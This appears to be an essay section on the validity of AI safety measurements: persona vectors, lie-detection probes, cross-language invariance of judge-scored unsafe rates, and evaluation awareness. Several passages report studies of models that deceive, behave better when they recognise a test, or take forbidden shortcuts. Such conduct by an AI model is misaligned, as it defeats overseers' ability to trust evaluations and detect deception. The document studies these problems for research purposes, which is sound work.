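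Persona vectors extend the difference of means from single responses to traits. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025 for "evil", sycophancy and hallucination. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method requires only a description of the trait in words. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract its average activity when avoiding the trait from its average activity when showing it.

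Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifted a model along a trait's vector and how much of the trait the model later showed. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers the explanation that fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector b to the model's activations. If b = αv, where v is a persona vector, fine-tuning is equivalent to steering along v with strength α. The size of the shift would then be a natural measure of how strongly fine-tuning steers the model toward the trait.

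That correlation, like any validity coefficient, needs a comparison. Bad training data can raise several unwanted traits at once, so the shift along the sycophancy vector should predict later sycophancy better than the shift along the "evil" vector does. The sycophancy shift should also predict scores from a judge that wasn't used to build the vector.

In a smaller dose-response test, *Neural Transparency* (2025) used prompts that called for a trait at five levels and found that persona scores rose roughly linearly with the level, though only weakly for hallucination. The persona vectors were also derived from prompts that called for the trait, so this shared method means the result may reflect only similar wording in the two sets of prompts.

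Zhong and Li (2026) provide a better check in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They extracted separate vectors for opposite traits, such as hostile and patient, and steered two small models with them. The two vectors in each pair had roughly mirror-image effects on hostility and emotional attunement. The method doesn't guarantee this result, so the result supports the claim that the vectors capture the traits.

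A vector's name can be broader than what the vector captures. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that emotional validation was rare among the responses behind a "sycophantic" vector. Such a vector might predict how often a model gives in on facts but miss most of what ELEPHANT measures. Steering can change agreement and praise separately, so a single sycophancy vector would need evidence for each facet. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also leaves open whether its map of traits applies to other models or survives fine-tuning.

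### When a probe and behaviour disagree

When a probe flags a response that looks honest by every behavioural test, the model may be concealing something, or the probe may be reacting to the role in the prompt, a broken formatting rule or a topic that fine-tuning has made unusual. If a model contradicts its own earlier answers and the probe doesn't flag it, the probe may have missed a lie, or the belief may not be active in this conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model that promoted a fictional company to business customers only. Their probe detected the model's denials almost perfectly with those customers (0.997) but much less well with free users (0.75), with whom the model behaved as if it had no such goal.

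When a probe and a behavioural test disagree, neither should be trusted by default. A researcher can first ask the model about the same fact in a neutral setting, then change the suspected distraction while keeping the fact the same. If the flag disappears when the only change is that the answer follows the requested format, the probe was probably wrong. If the flag remains after such changes and the neutral answer contradicts the response, the evidence for a lie is much stronger. Asking the model whether it lied adds less evidence, because many probes read the activations produced by that same question.

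Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will help auditors decide where to look, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. Current probes are good enough to guide auditors in some settings, but not to support confident claims about beliefs, because a probe can detect one kind of lie almost perfectly and score another kind as more honest than honest statements.

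### Whether a successful probe satisfies Borsboom

Accurate detection by a probe shows that the model's activity contains information distinguishing lies from honest responses, but the model may not use that information when it answers. Accurate detection alone therefore does not meet Borsboom's demand that the attribute exist and cause the scores, even though probes seem well placed to meet it because their scores come directly from the model's activity.

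Jayabahu's steering experiments show that a direction that tracks the truth perfectly can have little effect on whether a model answers truthfully. In the model that always deceived rivals, adding that direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version of Gemma that deceived because of its instructions, it moved the rate of truthful answers only between 37% and 52% on trials where the true bit was 1. The direction from the probe trained on allies tracked the truth less well but moved that rate between 16% and 93%. Steering was the same on every trial, so even the larger effect may be a general push toward answering 1 or 0, not a change in honesty.

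A direction that only detects lies or only changes answers therefore meets half of the requirement. A probe would come closer if the same fixed direction detected several kinds of lies and researchers could alter it to make the model lie or tell the truth, whichever answer was correct. The harmfulness direction has come closest so far, because it distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and altering it changes the model's verdict on them.

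Even a probe that met this standard for lies would detect a state of the model during one response, whereas honesty benchmarks rank models on a lasting tendency. Most researchers also train a separate probe for each model, so they cannot directly compare a score of 3 on one model with a score of 2 on another. To rank models, they would have to set each probe's threshold on cases where the truth is known, give every model the same incentives to lie, and use the probes to compare how often each model lies.

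## Whether scores mean the same across languages and prompt formats

A benchmark score may not mean the same thing when the prompts or the scoring change. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful prompts in English and 10% of the same prompts translated into Swahili. The model may be less safe in Swahili, but the translation may also have changed what the prompts ask for, or the judge may be stricter with Swahili answers.

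A measure has measurement invariance when equal scores mean equal amounts of the construct in every group or setting compared. Psychologists developed tests of invariance for groups of people, such as speakers of two languages who take translated versions of one questionnaire. For language models, the comparison is usually between languages, between prompt formats, or between tests and ordinary use.

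### Three levels of invariance

The tests start from an equation for each item:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The loading is how much the score rises when the construct rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected score when the construct is zero. Each level in the table adds a requirement to those of the level above it.

| Level | What has to be the same in both languages | What researchers can then compare |
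|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which constructs | The structure, such as whether refusing direct requests and refusing copyright requests are separate factors in both |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Gaps between models, and how steeply one construct rises with another |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores, such as a model's harmfulness in English and in Swahili |

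Suppose a judge's ratings equal 1 + 2 × harmfulness in English and 2 + 2 × harmfulness in Swahili, so the loadings match but the intercepts differ. Two models with harmfulness levels of 2 and 3 score 5 and 7 in English, and 6 and 8 in Swahili. The gap between the models is 2 points in both languages, so it can be compared across them. Each model scores 1 point higher in Swahili, but this comes from the intercept and is not evidence of greater harm. If the Swahili loading were 1, the models would score 4 and 5 in Swahili and would wrongly seem more alike than in English.

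A high correlation between scores in two languages does not establish scalar invariance, because correlation ignores a constant shift. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had language models fill in workplace questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees, once in Lithuanian and once in English. The two sets of answers correlated at .889 but differed by an average of 0.26 scale points per item.

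### How a judge can double the rate of unsafe answers

Suppose the harmfulness of a model's responses follows the same bell curve in two languages, with a standard deviation of 1. A judge calls a response unsafe if its harmfulness exceeds a threshold, which is 1.64 in English but only 1.28 in the second language. The table shows the result for three models that differ in average harmfulness.

| Model | Average harmfulness | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in the second language |
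|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −1 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Typical | 0 | 5% | 10% |
| Permissive | 1 | 26% | 39% |

The typical model's rate doubles although its responses are no more harmful. Lowering the threshold by 0.36 has the same effect as raising the intercept by 0.36. The shift is identical for all three models, but the cautious model's rate nearly triples while the permissive model's rises by half. In percentage points, the permissive model's rate rises the most. An analyst could therefore wrongly conclude that the second language is worst for cautious models, by comparing ratios, or for permissive ones, by comparing percentage points.

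Real judges can differ in this way. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 to score the same responses from Llama 3 8B, about 315 in each language. GPT-4o rated 9 English responses and 34 Korean responses unsafe, while Claude rated 8 and 49 unsafe. The Korean rate is therefore about four times the English rate according to GPT-4o and six times according to Claude, though the small English counts make both ratios imprecise.

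Unsafe rates also depend on whether invalid responses count in the total. GPT-4o marked 94 of 311 Swahili responses as invalid, and no English ones. The Swahili unsafe rate is 41% with the invalid responses included and 59% without them.

### Too few models for the standard test

The standard test of invariance is multi-group factor analysis. The researcher fits the factor model separately in each group, then constrains the loadings to be equal across groups, and then the intercepts as well. If the fit becomes clearly worse at one of these steps, the scores lack that level of invariance.

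Testing for measurement invariance usually takes hundreds of respondents. With 40 models and 300 items, the scores can vary in at most 39 independent ways, far too few to estimate 300 loadings and intercepts reliably in each language. If the models come from a few families, they provide even less information. A small study will also often miss a real difference between languages, and a researcher could mistake the null result for evidence of invariance. Finally, the usual test assumes that each group has different respondents, but here the same models answer in every language.

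Contreras had too few models even within a single language. The five-factor questionnaire scored .65 on the standard measure of fit, and researchers usually want at least .90. Contreras therefore relied on checking whether the same factors reappeared in a second half of the data and after leaving out each developer's models in turn. They mostly did, but the Verbosity factor changed a great deal without OpenAI's four models.

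Item-level screens are more practical. They look for differential item functioning between languages, as Stewart and colleagues did between developers on HarmBench. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses to the 315 prompts of a benchmark called MultiJail in ten languages. They tested 16 models from five developers under various sampling settings, which made 61 configurations. Their equation is

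log-odds of a safe response = α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

- θ is the model's general safety, and δ is its own gain or loss in that language.
- β is the prompt's difficulty in English, and γ is the overall difficulty of the language.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, which is the differential item functioning.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, so it acts as the loading.

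The equation needs anchors, prompts that work the same way in every language and so fix a common scale. The usual procedure found none because no suitable prompt was invariant across all ten languages, so Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts that differed least. In simulations, this worked well when some prompts became harder in translation and others easier. But when half the prompts shifted in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random.

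Even with good anchors, a judge that is stricter with every Bengali response would go undetected, because its strictness affects the anchors too. The equation also uses a single α per prompt for all languages, so it assumes metric invariance, meaning equal loadings across languages. A separate check casts doubt on that assumption, because it flagged prompts whose difference between languages depended on how safe the model was, as happens when loadings differ. On average, anchors were flagged in three of the nine other languages and the remaining candidates in 5.6.

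### Human checks on the judge

People who read two languages can detect a scoring threshold that shifts between them by scoring a sample of responses in each. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two open models in ten languages. The judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the languages.

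According to the human labels, each model's rate of acceptable responses in every language was within about 10–15% of its English rate. The judge made enough errors in Japanese and Telugu that they could create or hide a gap of that size, though strict and lenient errors can cancel out. The most common error was a lenient one, accepting responses that began with a warning and then supplied the harmful content.

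*BabelSafe* (2026) found steadier agreement across its 13 language settings, with human annotators agreeing with the benchmark's labels on 69.5% to 75.0% of responses written to be borderline. This is reassuring, but labels with the same error rate could still be too strict in one language and too lenient in another.

Having raters read machine translations is cheaper than using native speakers, but the raters may miss problems. In Zhang and colleagues' study, agreement with the judge averaged κ = 0.75 in the three languages for which native speakers helped, and 0.91 in the six that the raters read through Google Translate. With 30 responses per language, the difference could be due to chance, but translation might also remove ambiguities that a native speaker would notice.

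### Safety scores in different languages

Most comparisons find somewhat worse safety outside English. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) reports an average drop of 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, from English prompts to a four-language set among the 12 models without perfect scores. English makes up a quarter of that set, so the drop from English to the other three languages is about 0.04. The drop varies between models enough to change their ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than GPT-4o in English (0.65 to 0.56) but lower on the full set (0.53 to 0.57). In generalizability theory, this is an interaction between model and language, and adding more English prompts would not reveal it.

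*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a probe in which Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages. The comparison includes only the kinds of prompt that the model can attempt in all six languages.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested whether weaker command of a language explains such gaps, using ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, accuracy on a general knowledge test correlated −0.47 with the success of attacks, but the correlation was −0.03 after subtracting each model's average and each language's average. So a model that was weaker than usual in one language was not unusually easy to attack in that language. However, the benchmark's prompts also differ by country, so its results cannot separate the effects of language from those of local content.

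Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 versions of Grok. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The difference seems real for Grok. The researchers read 300 pairs of responses from the configurations that were worst in English and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in the other language. Only 2.2% of Grok's responses reflected a failure to understand the prompt.

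The broader pattern is less certain, because which models do worst in English depends partly on the prompts. On a second benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations were again less safe in English than in any other language tested, but these included eight new GPT configurations and no longer included eight Grok ones.

Agreement on individual prompts is a much stricter standard than agreement on averages. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that safety labels for the same prompt differ across South Asian languages about 90% of the time. Some divergence is expected, because complete agreement becomes rarer as languages are added. If each of ten translations independently kept the original label 80% of the time, all ten would keep it for only 11% of prompts. Averages can also match despite real differences, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. In the government exercise, the models were about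 as likely to fail only in Cantonese as only in English, and most of these mismatches came from differences in what the models wrote.

### Translations that change the question

Some MultiJail prompts change meaning in translation. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another turned drugging a drink into stealing one. If a model explains how to warm a car, that doesn't show it is less safe in that language. Zhang and colleagues found six such errors among the prompts with the most extreme language effects. But overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in language effects, so better translation would fix some outliers and leave most of the differences.

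A faithful translation can also change what a prompt tests. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts that still had extreme language effects, and judged that 12 involved an idea foreign to the speakers' culture or had lost their threatening tone. Vij and colleagues note that, because laws differ, one prompt about copyright no longer tested misuse for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016.

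This problem especially affects bias benchmarks, because stereotypes vary by country. BBQ's question about a Black and a White unemployed person relies on an American stereotype. A model might pass the Korean translation because the stereotype is rare in Korean text, even if the model is biased against groups that Koreans do stereotype. KoBBQ, a Korean version of BBQ, therefore drops some items, changes the groups in others and adds new items.

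Adapting the items brings the two tests closer to measuring the same construct, but makes their scores harder to compare. A bias score of 10% on Korean items about regional origin can't be called better or worse than 15% on American items about race. Items shared by both versions could serve as anchors, but only if their stereotypes are about equally strong in both countries. Without anchors, each version can still rank models for its own country, and researchers can compare the rankings.

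### Option order, wording and answer format

Prompt format can also distort comparisons between models within a single language. Suppose a multiple-choice sycophancy test always puts the flattering answer first. One model chooses it 70% of the time, but would choose it only 50% of the time if it came second. Another model chooses it 62% of the time in either position. The first model looks more sycophantic on the original test, but averaged over both positions it scores 60%, below the second model's 62%. If both models had favoured the first option equally, the original test would have overstated both scores but still ranked the models correctly.

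Wording and layout can also have this unequal effect, as Gupta and colleagues found with a formatting instruction. Changing the answer format can remove agreement between model rankings altogether. Contreras's self-descriptions and scenario items ranked the 25 models in orders that correlated at −.07 on average. The two formats therefore lacked even metric invariance and may have measured different things.

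Some settings matter less. When Zhang and colleagues varied how randomly the models chose their words, the verdict on individual prompts often changed, but no model's overall unsafe rate moved by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

### Prompts that models recognise as tests

A model that behaves better when a prompt looks like a test will get a harmfulness score that understates how harmful it is in ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two measures of whether a model recognizes a test: whether it mentions unprompted that it is being tested, and whether it can tell tests from real use when asked.

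Models can distinguish tests from real conversations very well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of standard tests, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. It also recognised nearly every transcript of a scheming test afterwards, but it had mentioned an evaluation in its reasoning at the time in only 26.8% of them.

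Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in six open models, but that its scores were barely related to whether a model mentioned a test. Counting mentions may therefore miss many cases in which a model recognizes a test. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no mention, which left little variation for the probe's scores to correlate with. The test prompts also came from different datasets than the ordinary ones, so the probe may have responded partly to style.

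Recognition threatens validity only if it changes the score. Researchers can check this by removing the signs of a test, adding more of them, or steering the model's internal activity to suppress recognition. If the score shifts, the original test does not stand for ordinary use. The results so far vary by model and behaviour:

- Suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.
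- Similar steering made Claude Mythos Preview more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or self-preservation, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a guide to Anthropic's report on the model.
- *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing recognition did not raise self-preservation scores in either of two open models. In one of them, steering toward recognition and steering away from it both lowered the score, so the steering itself may have disrupted the model.
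- In a small test by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, one added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

Models that recognise a test do not always look safer in it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose changed the score substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the score substantially in the opposite direction. What a model believes a test is for may therefore affect its score more than knowing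 that it is being tested.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic appear better at detecting signs of an evaluation. If such models also behave as researchers seem to want, sycophancy will correlate with good scores on safety tests even if it makes models no safer in ordinary use. That correlation could distort the nomological network.

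Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of American models within months. Anthropic's monitoring suggests that recognition now affects at least one choice in about two fifths of its newest model's audit transcripts, a larger share than for earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the behaviour changes or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the scores.

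One remedy is to test models on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new model write it. GPT-5.2 judged these transcripts to be tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method usually predicted the direction of the change. Across all 20 kinds, however, it did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, and it underestimated the frequency of one kind 21-fold. The same automated graders scored both the new replies and the real conversations, so a bias that affected both equally would not show up as a forecasting error.
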